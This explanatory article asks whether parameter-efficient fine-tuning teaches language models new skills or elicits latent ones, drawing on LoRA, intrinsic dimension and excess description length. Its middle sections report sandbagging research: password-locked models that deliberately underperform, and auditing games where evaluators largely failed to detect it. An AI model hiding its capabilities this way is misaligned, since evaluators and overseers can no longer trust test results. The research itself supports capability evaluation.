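# Whether parameter-efficient tuning teaches new skills or only elicits latent ones

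## What is trained and what stays frozen

Parameter-efficient tuning methods adapt a pretrained language model to a task by training a small set of parameters, often newly added ones, and leaving the rest frozen. Parameters, or weights, are the millions or billions of adjustable numbers in the model's neural network. Engineers adopted these methods mainly to save memory and storage, but the methods have since become evidence in a dispute about what further training does to a model. Some hold that it teaches the model a skill by adding structure that the task needs and the model lacked, while others hold that a little training elicits a skill already latent in the pretrained weights. The small number of trained parameters seems to favor the second view, but how strongly depends on which parts of the model each method can affect.

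### What pretraining leaves in the weights

Nearly all current language models are transformers, the architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each one. The length of that vector, written d, is the model's width. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. Each part computes a new vector and adds it to its input. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the result into probabilities for the next token.

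Attention moves information between positions in the text. Three weight matrices convert the vector at each position into a query, a key and a value. The match between one position's query and the keys of the positions it can see gives a set of weights that sum to one, and the output is the sum of the values under those weights:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Here dₖ is the length of a key. Several of these computations, called heads, run in parallel, and a fourth matrix combines their outputs.

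The feed-forward part works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix that usually expands it to four times its width, applies a nonlinear function (in the original design, one that sets negative numbers to zero), and multiplies by a second matrix to return to width d. Each entry of the wide middle vector is a neuron. In a standard transformer, the attention matrices hold 4d² parameters per layer and the feed-forward matrices hold 8d², so two-thirds of these weights are in the feed-forward parts.

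Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, examined what those weights hold after pretraining. They describe each neuron as having a "key", the weights that determine when it fires, and a "value", the vector it adds to the output when it does. They sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and retrieved the 25 training passages that most activated each one. Graduate students looked for patterns in these passages and found at least one for every key. A key in the first layer responded to passages ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer to passages about television shows. The evidence on values is weaker. In the upper layers, a value's highest-scoring token matched the token that followed the passage that most activated its key up to 3.5% of the time. This is far above the chance rate of 0.0004%, but it leaves most values unexplained.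 In the lower layers, the match rate was close to zero.

Pretraining starts with random numbers in all these matrices and adjusts them to make the model better at predicting text, using up to tens of trillions of tokens. The result is the base model. Whatever it has learned about grammar, facts or arithmetic is stored only in these weights, and every method below either changes the weights or leaves them fixed and changes something else.

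### Full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning continues training every weight on data for the new task. A weight matrix W becomes W + ΔW, where ΔW can be any matrix of the same shape. Only the data and the length of training limit the change.

The drawback of full fine-tuning is that each task needs its own copy of the model. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) puts the memory needed to fully fine-tune GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion parameters, at 1.2 terabytes and the size of each resulting copy at 350 gigabytes.

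### Soft prompts and prefixes

A soft prompt changes only the model's input and leaves all its weights frozen. An ordinary text prompt is limited to tokens from the vocabulary. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) instead places p trainable vectors of width d before the embeddings of the real text, and training can move those vectors anywhere in the embedding space. The model processes them as it would any other token embeddings. The parameter count is p × d, so a soft prompt of 20 vectors at width 4,096 has 81,920 parameters.

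Lester and colleagues tested the method on T5, a family of Google models, with eight English comprehension tasks. Soft prompts fell well short of full fine-tuning on the smaller models but matched it on the largest, which has 11 billion parameters. The matching result used 100 vectors, or 409,600 parameters, though a single vector also gave strong results on the largest model. These counts leave out an earlier round of training. T5 was originally trained to fill in gaps in text, and before freezing the models for the main experiments, the team trained all their weights for another 100,000 steps on ordinary next-word prediction. They did this once for all tasks. It made only a modest difference at the largest size, but the smaller models depended on it.

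In *Prefix-Tuning*, Li and Liang (2021) observed that the right context makes a word more likely, as "Barack" does for "Obama", and asked whether training could find a context that makes a model perform a whole task. Their method adds trained keys and values to the attention in every layer, where they are processed as if they came from earlier tokens. A prefix therefore affects each layer directly, whereas a soft prompt sets only the first layer's input and leaves the frozen weights to compute everything above it. But a prefix doesn't alter attention's weight matrices, which limits what it can change.

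Training the prefix directly was unstable, so Li and Liang used an auxiliary network to generate it from a smaller matrix, then discarded the network after training. The method trained only 0.1% as many parameters as full fine-tuning and did about as well at turning data tables into sentences. It did somewhat worse at summarizing news, scoring 35.05 against 37.25 on a measure of overlap with reference summaries.

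### Inserted adapter modules

An adapter, in the broad sense, is any small trained module added to a frozen model. *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* (Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues, 2019) describes the early version for language models, which inserts one module after the attention part of every layer and another after the feed-forward part. Each module shrinks its input vector from width d to a much smaller width m, applies a nonlinear function, expands the result back to d and adds it to the input. With bias terms, one module has 2md + d + m parameters. Its weights start near zero, so at first it passes its input through almost unchanged and the model behaves like the base model.

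An inserted module can compute something new from the vector it receives, which a soft prompt cannot do. On GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tasks, Google's BERT model averaged 80.0 with these modules and 80.4 with full fine-tuning. The parameters trained for each task equaled 3.6% of the model. The modules slow the model down because each must finish before the next part of the model can begin. Hu and colleagues measured delays of 20 to 30% when a small model processed one short text at a time.

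### Low-rank adapters

The low-rank adapter, or LoRA, avoids that delay and is now the most widely used of these methods. It leaves a weight matrix W frozen and trains a correction beside it:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B is d × r and A is r × k. The number r is the rank, usually far smaller than d or k, and α is a fixed constant that scales the correction. An input vector x passes through W, and also through A, which reduces it to r numbers, and then B, which expands those to the full output width. The layer adds the two results. A starts with random entries and B with zeros, so the correction starts at zero.

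The rank limits the kind of change as well as its size. The product BA is a sum of r terms, each of which measures how far the input points in one direction and adds a proportional amount of one output vector. At rank 1, the adapter on a given matrix can respond to only one direction in the input and can move the output only along a single line.

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix W, a rank-16 adapter has 131,072 entries, split equally between B and A. W has 16,777,216 entries, so the adapter trains 0.78% as many. The count grows in proportion to the rank, reaching 3.1% at rank 64 and 12.5% at rank 256. Because BA has the same shape as W, an engineer can add it to W after training, and the finished model runs as fast as the original.

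Practitioners also have to choose which matrices receive an adapter. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices, usually those for queries and values, and froze the feed-forward parts. Later practitioners tend to adapt all the matrices. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* supports this with experiments on an 8-billion-parameter model. Adapters on attention alone did worse than adapters on the feed-forward parts alone, although both had about 250 million trained parameters.

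The table gives the counts for a whole transformer with 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and the standard proportions described above. It leaves out embeddings and other small components.

| Method | What it touches | Trained parameters | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Every weight matrix | 6.44 billion | 100% |
| Soft prompt, 20 vectors | The input to the first layer | 81,920 | 0.0013% |
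| Prefix, 20 positions | Keys and values that attention reads in every layer | 5.2 million | 0.08% |
| Inserted modules, m = 16 | The outputs of both parts of every layer | 8.7 million | 0.13% |
| LoRA, rank 16, query and value matrices | How attention forms queries and values | 8.4 million | 0.13% |
| LoRA, rank 16, all matrices | Every weight matrix, within the rank limit | 37.7 million | 0.59% |

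### Kinds of training

The choice of which parameters to train is separate from the choice of what to train them on. Most of the methods above can be combined with any of the following.

Supervised training gives the model an input and a target output, and raises the probability of that target token by token. Instruction tuning is supervised training on pairs of requests and good responses. Continued pretraining extends next-word training on a large body of raw text, rather than pairs, from one domain such as program code. It uses far more data than instruction tuning. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* by Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), continued pretraining on code used 20 billion tokens, while the instruction dataset for code contained 73 million.

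In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own answers rather than on supplied target text. A person or a program scores the answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

### How little training is enough

Hu and colleagues reported the result that made low-rank adapters popular. They adapted GPT-3 by training 4.7 million parameters, equal to about 0.003% of the model and only enough for rank-1 adapters on the query and value matrices of its 96 layers. The adapted model scored 73.4% at translating questions into database queries, against 73.8% for full fine-tuning, a difference within the noise. It scored 91.7% against 89.5% at judging whether one sentence follows from another, and it also did better at summarizing conversations. A soft prompt with 3.2 million parameters fell well short of full fine-tuning, scoring 63.1% on the database queries.

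Early reports of this kind call for care, because an adapter may beat full fine-tuning by two points only because the full fine-tuning baseline was poorly tuned. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) surveyed 64 studies, mostly of refinements to LoRA, and found that fewer than 30% had tuned the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri et al., 2026) cites a 2022 re-test in which LoRA fell 0.7 to 1.9 points behind full fine-tuning once the comparison used separate data for choosing and for scoring models.

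Their own experiment shows how much the learning rate can affect the comparison. They trained a model of 396 million parameters to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, with 15 runs per method and a LoRA adapter about one-fiftieth the size of the model. At conventional learning rates, full fine-tuning led by 2.1 points. When they used the same search to pick the learning rate for both methods, LoRA led by 0.4 points, a difference small enough to count as equivalent under a margin fixed in advance. *ZooWork-ShopRanker* (2026), a smaller comparison on ranking products for online shoppers, also found that LoRA matched or slightly beat full fine-tuning while training about 1% of the parameters.

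O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, ran the broadest of these tests, with 72 matched pairs of full fine-tuning and LoRA runs across nine models and four commercial datasets. Full fine-tuning had lower or equal prediction error in every pair, but the margins were small, and LoRA recovered a median of 98% of the improvement. Those adapters had rank 64 and trained 3 to 13% of the parameters, so they do not by themselves support a claim about 1%. In a follow-up on two of the models, the same team cut the rank to 8, training roughly half a percent of the parameters, and the error rose by no more than 0.01 nats per token (a nat is the natural-logarithm unit of prediction error). Each run used only 5,000 training examples, which is typical of commercial fine-tuning but far less data than pretraining uses.

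On a wide range of ordinary tasks, training under 1% of a model's parameters often works about as well as training all of them. Low-rank adapters do worse on some heavier training in code and mathematics. Hu and colleagues did not expect a small rank to be enough for every task, and gave a task in a language missing from pretraining as an example of where it would likely fail. When a small update does match full fine-tuning, either the task requires the model to learn very little that is new, or the update can store more than its size suggests.

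## What it means to teach a skill or to elicit one

A skill is latent in a model if the model does not show it by default but can show it after very little added information, which can come from a prompt, a few training examples or a small change to the weights. Eliciting a skill means getting the model to show a latent one, whereas teaching a skill means adding structure that the task needs and the model lacked, such as the vocabulary of a language missing from its training text.

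Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, use a narrower definition. They say a model exhibits a capability if it answers well across a representative set of inputs, and possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A reasonable prompt cannot supply the skill itself. To test whether a model can translate French words, for example, a tester may ask it to imitate a professional translator but may not give it a French-English dictionary.

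This definition leaves out skills that a little fine-tuning would bring out but no prompt does. The dispute over parameter-efficient tuning is largely about such skills, so the wider definition is more useful here. The dictionary rule still applies, so even a short training example teaches the skill if it contains what the task needs.

### Why a test score cannot separate the two

A higher test score after fine-tuning shows that the model changed, but not whether it already had the skill, because the test measures only what the model outputs. A model that cannot add would score zero on an arithmetic test, and so would one that can add but responds to each problem by writing more problems. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, note that a model can start from the same score whether a skill is latent or absent, and that further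 training can raise the score in either case.

The problem persists even when testers know that some models may be underperforming. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, some of which scored below their ability on certain tests, and a second team tried to identify which ones did. The second team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and measure the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five correctly.

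### The argument from small updates

If scores cannot settle the matter, the size of the update might. The argument has three steps:

1. A tiny update produced the skill.
2. A tiny update cannot carry the information the skill needs.
3. So the skill was already in the model.

There is good evidence that tiny updates can produce large gains. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and that training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. At 32 bits each, 100 parameters hold at most 3,200 bits, or 400 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph of plain text.

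The claim that a tiny update cannot carry the skill is harder to defend, because a tiny share of a large model can still hold a lot of information. At 16 bits each, the 4.7 million parameters that Hu and colleagues trained for GPT-3 take up 9 megabytes, enough for the plain text of a dozen novels. Training does not fill all of that space, but whether the skill fits also depends on the skill's size, which is usually unknown. How sophisticated a skill looks can be a poor guide to its size. Naming the capitals of the world looks simpler than sorting a list, but it requires a separate entry for every country, while sorting takes a few lines of code.

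The conclusion also goes further than the premises. If a skill needs more information than the update holds, the frozen weights must have supplied the rest. They may have held the complete skill, or only parts that the update combined.

### Intrinsic dimension

One way to estimate what a task needs is to count how many adjustable numbers are enough to learn it. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, did this by training networks along a limited number of random directions:

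θ = θ₀ + Pz

Here θ₀ holds the network's D starting weights, z holds d trained numbers, and P is a fixed random matrix that spreads those d numbers across all D weights. Li and colleagues raised d until the network reached 90% of the score of an ordinary, fully trained one, and called that value of d the intrinsic dimension.

Their toy example shows why d can be small. It has 1,000 weights in ten groups of 100, and the task is to make each group sum to a set number. This imposes ten constraints and leaves the weights free to move in the other 990 dimensions, so almost any ten random directions lead to a solution. The intrinsic dimension is 1,000 − 990 = 10. Mathematicians call this difference the co-dimension of the solution set, and *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) bases a general definition on it.

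*Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) applied the method to pretrained models. RoBERTa-Large, a Facebook model with about 355 million parameters, needed 322 trained numbers to detect whether two sentences were paraphrases, or 207 when some of those numbers set how strongly each layer changed. Recognizing duplicate questions took 774.

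In these figures, a few hundred numbers are enough to reach 90% of the final score from full fine-tuning. This is often misread as 90% of what fine-tuning adds. About two-thirds of the sentence pairs in the paraphrase test are paraphrases, so a model that always answers yes scores about 67%. If full fine-tuning scores 90%, the threshold is 81%, and reaching it takes only about 60% of the gain over always answering yes. That share of the gain is still a large effect for so few numbers.

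The results from random starting weights show why a low count is not enough to prove latency.

| Starting weights | Task | Weights in the network | Trained numbers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Balancing a simulated pole | 562 | 4 |
| Random | Handwritten digits, convolutional network | 44,426 | 290 |
| Random | Handwritten digits, fully connected network | 199,210 | 750 |
| Random | Small color photographs, convolutional network | 62,006 | 2,900 |
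| Random | Handwritten digits with random labels | 959,610 | 190,000 |
| Random | ImageNet, a large photograph collection | 1,248,424 | Over 500,000 |
| Pretrained | Paraphrases, RoBERTa-Large | About 355 million | 322 |
| Pretrained | Duplicate questions, RoBERTa-Large | About 355 million | 774 |

A skill that can be learned by training only a few numbers was not necessarily latent. A convolutional network learned to read digits with 290 trained numbers, fewer than RoBERTa-Large needed for paraphrases, even though its frozen weights were random and had never been trained on digits. The frozen part did help, because the network's design assumes that neighboring pixels belong together. When Li and colleagues scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way, the network needed 1,400 trained numbers instead of 290.

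Comparing the same task across different starting points gives better evidence. Aghajanyan and colleagues pretrained a smaller model, RoBERTa-Base, from scratch and measured the intrinsic dimension of six language tasks every 10,000 steps. The intrinsic dimension fell steadily, although pretraining never used the data for those tasks. The tasks stayed the same, so the drop must have come from how pretraining changed the weights.

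Larger pretrained models also tended to need fewer trained numbers for the paraphrase task. Size alone had little effect on this count in 20 fully connected networks that Li and colleagues trained on digits from random weights. The largest network had 24 times as many weights as the smallest, but the count varied by a factor of only 1.33. This suggests that larger language models need fewer trained numbers because pretraining has stored more in them. The evidence is indirect, since the language models also differed in their pretraining.

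A small update does run out of capacity when the labels are random. When 50,000 images were labeled by chance, there was no rule to learn, so the network had to store the labels themselves, which took 3.8 trained parameters per label. The second step of the argument is therefore strong for skills made up of many arbitrary facts but weak for skills that follow a compact rule.

### Skills that experimenters hid

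With ordinary models, nobody knows whether a skill was present before fine-tuning. Greenblatt and colleagues removed that uncertainty by deliberately hiding skills in models. They fine-tuned models to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. For coding and mathematics, the strong model had 7 billion parameters and the weak one had 1 billion. The locked model's score with the password shows what it can do, so that score serves as a ceiling for attempts to recover the skill without it. These experiments varied the number of training examples, not the number of trained parameters.

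On coding and mathematics problems, many passes of training on a single correct solution were often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, took a few hundred examples. Each of its answers is one letter, which carries far less information than a worked solution. Training on one branch of mathematics also restored performance on the others, and when a model had locks on both coding and mathematics, training on one usually restored the other. The suppression was shallow, since a little more fine-tuning removed locks that fine-tuning had created.

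Recovery fell short in several situations:

- **Demonstrations the model could not imitate well.** One task was to explain what was wrong with a piece of code. Training on GPT-4's explanations left the model well below its ceiling, but training on samples from the strong model brought it close.
- **Weak demonstrations.** Solutions from a less able model raised the locked model above that model's own score but not to the ceiling, however many examples it trained on.
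- **No demonstrations.** Reinforcement learning recovered most of the coding skill when the locked model's visible behavior included some correct answers. In mathematics, the imitation of the 1-billion-parameter model produced too few for training to reinforce.

Failing to elicit a skill is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* adds that human demonstrations may not match a model's best way of working. On one set of research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts.

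Password locks may also be easier to undo than whatever keeps a skill latent in an ordinary model. On two of the four main tasks, even training on the weak model's answers slightly raised the locked model's score. To test whether the locks were easy to undo because they were added by fine-tuning, Greenblatt and colleagues trained small models from scratch on a toy task with the lock in place from the start. These models took two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked by fine-tuning, but the number of examples was still small. A difference that is harder to remove is that, in most of the main experiments, the team had first trained the strong model specifically for the task, which may have made the hidden skill unusually easy to elicit.

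In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning with prompting and activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity as it runs. They tested password locks and a more robust lock based on circuit-breaking, a technique that disrupts the internal representations behind a behavior. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden skill under both kinds of lock, but steering failed. On code generation, only fine-tuning recovered the skill from the circuit-broken model. They recommend fine-tuning wherever testers can use it.

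Steering-like methods have improved since then. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes one that needs only about 40 pairs of examples, although it is still limited on circuit-broken models. Each pair contrasts the model's normal activity with its underperforming activity, so the tester needs some way to produce normal activity. Fine-tuning is still the most widely used method, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026).

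Quick recovery does not prove that a skill was latent either. When Taylor and colleagues trained models on a single correct demonstration, every underperforming model regained its full performance. But some models that had not been underperforming improved too, one of them by 10 points on a difficult science exam. One underperforming model gained about 35 points on computer-security puzzles, although supplying its password raised its score by only 13. On tic-tac-toe, most models rose to nearly 100%, but the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves in the demonstration. By the dictionary rule, that single demonstration counts as teaching.

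### Hard cases

#### A known skill in a new format

In a variation on the password experiment, Greenblatt and colleagues trained a model to solve mathematics problems well in English with standard notation, and badly in Spanish with plain-text notation. This training included no good answers in the Spanish format, but a few such answers were then enough to make the model solve problems correctly in that format. The model already had the mathematical skill, and the examples only had to extend it to the Spanish format.

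Donoway and colleagues explain that one example can have a large effect because it can show which kind of response a task calls for. Suitable responses to "What is 2 + 2?", for instance, include "4", "2 × 2" and "A simple addition problem". Picking one of m known procedures takes log₂ m bits, so ten bits are enough to choose among about a thousand. They also recommend scoring only the answer, because a model can learn a format quickly and appear to have gained a skill.

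Training would have to teach the model more if the answer format were less familiar. If the answers had to be in a cipher the model had never encountered, for example, training would have to teach it the code for every letter, although the mathematics would still be latent.

#### A new combination of known steps

Suppose a model can carry out 20 procedures, and a task requires five of them in a particular order. Specifying the sequence takes 5 × log₂ 20, or about 22 bits, which is little enough that training the model to follow it counts as eliciting. This assumes each step produces its result in a form the next step can use. If it doesn't, training has to add new structure to connect the steps.

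The number of steps in a task also matters. If a model gets each step right half the time, it completes a chain of ten steps about once in 1,000 attempts and a chain of 30 about once in a billion. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) describes such long chains as lying behind a barrier, because ordinary sampling rarely produces all the unlikely intermediate steps in a single attempt. Search can get past the barrier by saving promising partial attempts, and so can rewards for individual steps.

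#### A skill that appears once in a thousand samples

Li and Liu define elicitation as making behaviors more frequent when a model can already produce them within a limited budget of sampling and search, and creation as extending the range of behaviors it can produce within that budget. The limit matters because a language model gives nearly every string of text some probability above zero, so it could produce almost any correct answer in principle. On this view, a skill that appears once in a thousand samples is latent if the budget is several thousand samples but absent if it is ten.

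Their analysis also shows how such a skill can seem to appear from nowhere. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. With that penalty, the ideal result of training is

q(y) ∝ p₀(y) exp(R(y)/β)

where p₀(y) is the original probability of an answer, R(y) is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Let correct answers have a probability of 0.001 and a reward of 1, and let all others have a reward of 0. With β at 0.1, the share of correct answers rises to 96%. With β at 0.2, it reaches only 13%. The jump to 96% looks like a new skill, although training has only reweighted answers that the model already gave.

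The frequency of correct answers alone can still mislead. If every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, random guessing is right once in a thousand times. Training could make the correct guesses common by adding about ten bits of information for each problem, but that information wouldn't help with new problems. If the rare successes come from a sound method that the model seldom uses, about ten bits could select that method for all problems. Disputes over pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct, are partly about whether the correct samples come from guessing or from a sound method.

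### A difference of degree

Teaching a skill and eliciting one differ in degree, according to how much information training or a prompt must add to a particular base model before it reaches a given score on new examples of the task. The less information the model needs, the more latent the skill. Aghajanyan and colleagues interpret intrinsic dimension in much the same way, as the length of the shortest description of a task given the pretrained model.

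*Bits That Count* reports that skills at the eliciting end of the scale take orders of magnitude less information to reach comparable performance than skills at the teaching end. It measures this information as excess description length, the bits of generalizable information a model takes from its training data. The amount also depends on the score required and the training method, so the same skill can be easy to elicit at a modest level but need teaching at a high one.

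A small update is good evidence that a skill was latent only if the same task would need much more information without the pretrained weights. Digit recognition doesn't meet this condition, because a network with random weights could learn it by training only a few hundred parameters. The evidence is stronger for the language tasks, because they needed smaller updates as pretraining went on.

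## Measuring the difference in bits

Excess description length measures, in bits, how much a model had to learn from its training data. The idea comes from data compression, where better predictions allow shorter messages. Engineers can compute it from the model's loss on each training example and its final loss on a test set, both of which ordinary fine-tuning already records.

### Why a loss is also a code length

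A language model gives a probability to every possible answer. Its loss on an example is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one:

loss = −log₂ p(correct answer)

With logarithms to base 2, the loss is in bits. On a four-choice question, a model that is purely guessing gives the correct choice a probability of 1/4, so its loss is 2 bits. The loss is 1 bit at a probability of 1/2 and zero at a probability of 1.

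A model's loss in bits is also the length of a message that identifies the correct answer. Suppose two people share a model that gives choice A a probability of 1/2, B 1/4, and C and D 1/8 each. They can agree to write A as 0, B as 10, C as 110 and D as 111. The length of each code equals the model's loss when that answer is correct. Losses are rarely whole numbers, but arithmetic coding can combine a series of answers into one message only slightly longer than the sum of their losses, as *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) explains.

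Donoway and colleagues apply this to fine-tuning with a story about two people. Alice has a set of training questions with their answers, while Bob has only the questions. They start with identical copies of a base model and have agreed on every detail of the training procedure. Alice wants Bob to end up with her fine-tuned model, but sending billions of weights would be expensive, so she sends the answers instead:

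1. Alice and Bob both run their current model on the next question.
2. Alice encodes the correct answer using the model's probabilities and sends it. The message is as long as the model's loss.
3. Bob decodes the answer using the same probabilities.
4. Both train on that example in exactly the same way, so their models stay identical.
5. They repeat this until they run out of questions.

The loss on each example has to be measured before the model trains on it, because Bob cannot train on an answer he has not yet received. Once he has all the answers, he and Alice can keep training on the same data without sending anything more. The total number of bits sent is therefore the sum of the losses from the first pass. In practice, models train in batches, so the losses for a whole batch are measured before the model updates on it.

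Bob can reconstruct the weights from Alice's message, even though no part of it describes them. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that the bits that encode the answers must therefore also carry the information about the model. The remaining problem is to separate the information about the model from the information about the answers.

### Subtracting what the model never learns

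Even a finished model is unsure of some answers, and Alice has to pay for that uncertainty on every question. The definition removes this cost by subtracting the final test loss once for each example:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L_test

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i just before the model trains on it, n is the number of examples, and L_test is the finished model's average loss on new questions of the same kind. Each example adds the amount by which its loss exceeds L_test, so the total is the area between the loss curve for the first pass and a horizontal line at L_test. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses a similar area to estimate the description length of a trained model.

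An older measure, surplus description length, subtracts the lowest loss that any model of the same kind could reach. That figure is usually unknown, so Donoway and colleagues replaced it with the loss the model actually reached.

Suppose a model trains on 1,000 four-choice questions. It starts by guessing, so its initial loss is 2 bits per question. In two of the three cases below, its test loss falls to 0.3 bits per question by the end of training.

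| Course of training | Sum of first-pass losses | 1,000 × final test loss | Excess description length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss drops to 0.3 after 5 examples | 308.5 bits | 300 bits | 8.5 bits |
| Loss falls in a straight line over all 1,000 | 1,150 bits | 300 bits | 850 bits |
| Labels are random and loss stays at 2 | 2,000 bits | 2,000 bits | 0 bits |

When the loss drops early, only five examples have a loss above the final level, each by 1.7 bits, for a total of 8.5 bits. When the loss falls in a straight line over 1,000 examples, the average excess is half of 1.7, or 0.85 bits per example, for a total of 850 bits. A test before and after training would show the same improvement in both cases, but the model needed a hundred times as much information in the second.

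### What the toy models explain

Donoway and colleagues use several simplified learning problems to show what the measure counts. Real training mixes the effects seen in these problems, so the problems illustrate the measure but don't predict how a network will learn.

With random labels, the training answers carry no information about the test answers. A model might still memorize all 1,000 labels over many passes, which would take up to 2,000 bits of storage. Excess description length stays near zero because memorizing those labels does not help with new questions. If it makes the model confidently wrong on them, the test loss can rise above 2 bits and the result becomes negative. The measure therefore counts only information that generalizes, and an adapter may store much more.

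In another toy model, a single example can settle which rule applies, even though a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit on average. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to 1,024 rules, and only one of them gives the answer "yes" to a certain question. The model then gives "yes" a probability of 1/1,024. If "yes" is correct, that answer takes 10 bits to encode and rules out every rule but one. If the rules had instead split evenly on every question, each answer would have taken one bit and halved the list, so the model would have needed ten examples. The total is 10 bits either way. Once only one rule remains, further examples add nothing to the total, although the improvement applies to every future question.

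Learning many separate facts follows a different course. In this toy model, the task consists of K facts, each example shows one of them at random, and seeing a fact once is enough to learn it. If knowing a fact lowers the loss by Δ bits, the expected count after n examples is

EDL ≈ KΔ [1 − (1 + n/K) e^(−n/K)]

A model learning the capitals of 200 countries might start by guessing among all 200, at about 7.6 bits per answer. After 20 examples, the excess is only about 0.36 bits per example, because the model predicted nearly every answer poorly during training but would still do almost as badly on the test questions. The excess peaks at about 2.3 bits per example after roughly 360 examples, when the model has seen five-sixths of the countries. It then declines as repeats become common, and the total levels off near 1,500 bits.

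Rare inputs contribute little to the count. If a rule lowers the loss by Δ on a share π of the inputs, it lowers the average test loss by πΔ. For example, a rule that saves 1.7 bits on 1% of questions saves 0.017 bits per question on average, and only about ten questions in a random sample of 1,000 would involve it. A model could therefore learn something entirely new and difficult on those ten questions while the overall count stayed small.

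Learning an answer format can look like an early gain in skill. Suppose a model that cannot do the task has to write "The answer is" before its choice. The wording adds 10 bits to the loss on each of the first five examples and nothing afterwards, while the choice adds 2 bits on every example. The loss falls from 12 bits to 2 and the count reaches 50 bits, although the model is no better at choosing. Scoring only the choice avoids this problem, as does teaching the format beforehand, for example with a few worked examples in the prompt.

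### Limiting the number of trained parameters

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* limits the information that fine-tuning can add by limiting how many parameters it can change. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half the performance gap between the base model and the fully fine-tuned one. For example, if the base model scores 20 and full fine-tuning raises it to 80, a restricted run that scores 50 recovers half the gap.

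As the number of trained parameters increased, recovery followed a logistic curve, rising slowly, then steeply, and leveling off as it approached full recovery. The curve fit models of different sizes and families and tasks of different formats and subjects. It also held for reasoning models and when models could use more computation to answer.

The parameters were chosen at random, so the parameter counts are upper limits on the number needed, and a well-chosen set might do as well with fewer. The random choice also makes it unlikely that training merely found a few parameters that happened to control the task. The paper's simplified explanation is that each trained parameter helps encode a route to knowledge the model already has.

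The size of the gains does not show what they consist of. If a base model scores poorly mainly because it ignores the required format, tuning a few parameters could close much of the gap by fixing the format. The parameter count also gives only an upper limit on how much information an update can hold. For a hundred parameters that limit is 3,200 bits, which is enough to hold what the model learned in either of the 1,000-question runs that reached a test loss of 0.3. Excess description length is more informative because it estimates how much information the model took from the data.

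### How eliciting and teaching differ as data grows

A single measurement may not be enough to tell the two apart. If training in the straight-line case had stopped after 100 examples, the loss would have reached 1.83 bits. The excess would have averaged 0.085 bits per example, giving a count of 8.5 bits, the same as in the early-drop case. But the loss would have fallen by only 0.17 bits per question, compared with 1.7 in the early-drop case.

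As the dataset grows to 1,000 examples, the number of bits per example falls tenfold from 0.085 to 0.0085 in the early-drop case and rises tenfold from 0.085 to 0.85 in the straight-line case.

*Bits That Count* tests for such signatures in real models, on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Donoway and colleagues, whose theory grew out of these experiments, report that excess description length per token falls steadily as the dataset grows when training elicits a skill, but rises at first when training teaches one. The patterns held across Meta's Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and a 1-billion-parameter model named for TinyStories, a collection of very simple stories.

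On its own, a rising curve could reflect a difficult task rather than a missing skill. To separate the two, the experimenters changed what a model had learned before training on the task. In one test, models first learned to multiply in operator notation. A task that had shown the pattern of teaching then showed the pattern of eliciting, and the amount of information fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. This is the strongest evidence that the measure tracks prior knowledge, because the experimenters changed that knowledge directly. In another control, they shuffled the labels at random and the number of bits fell to nearly zero, so the measure does not merely reflect the amount of training.

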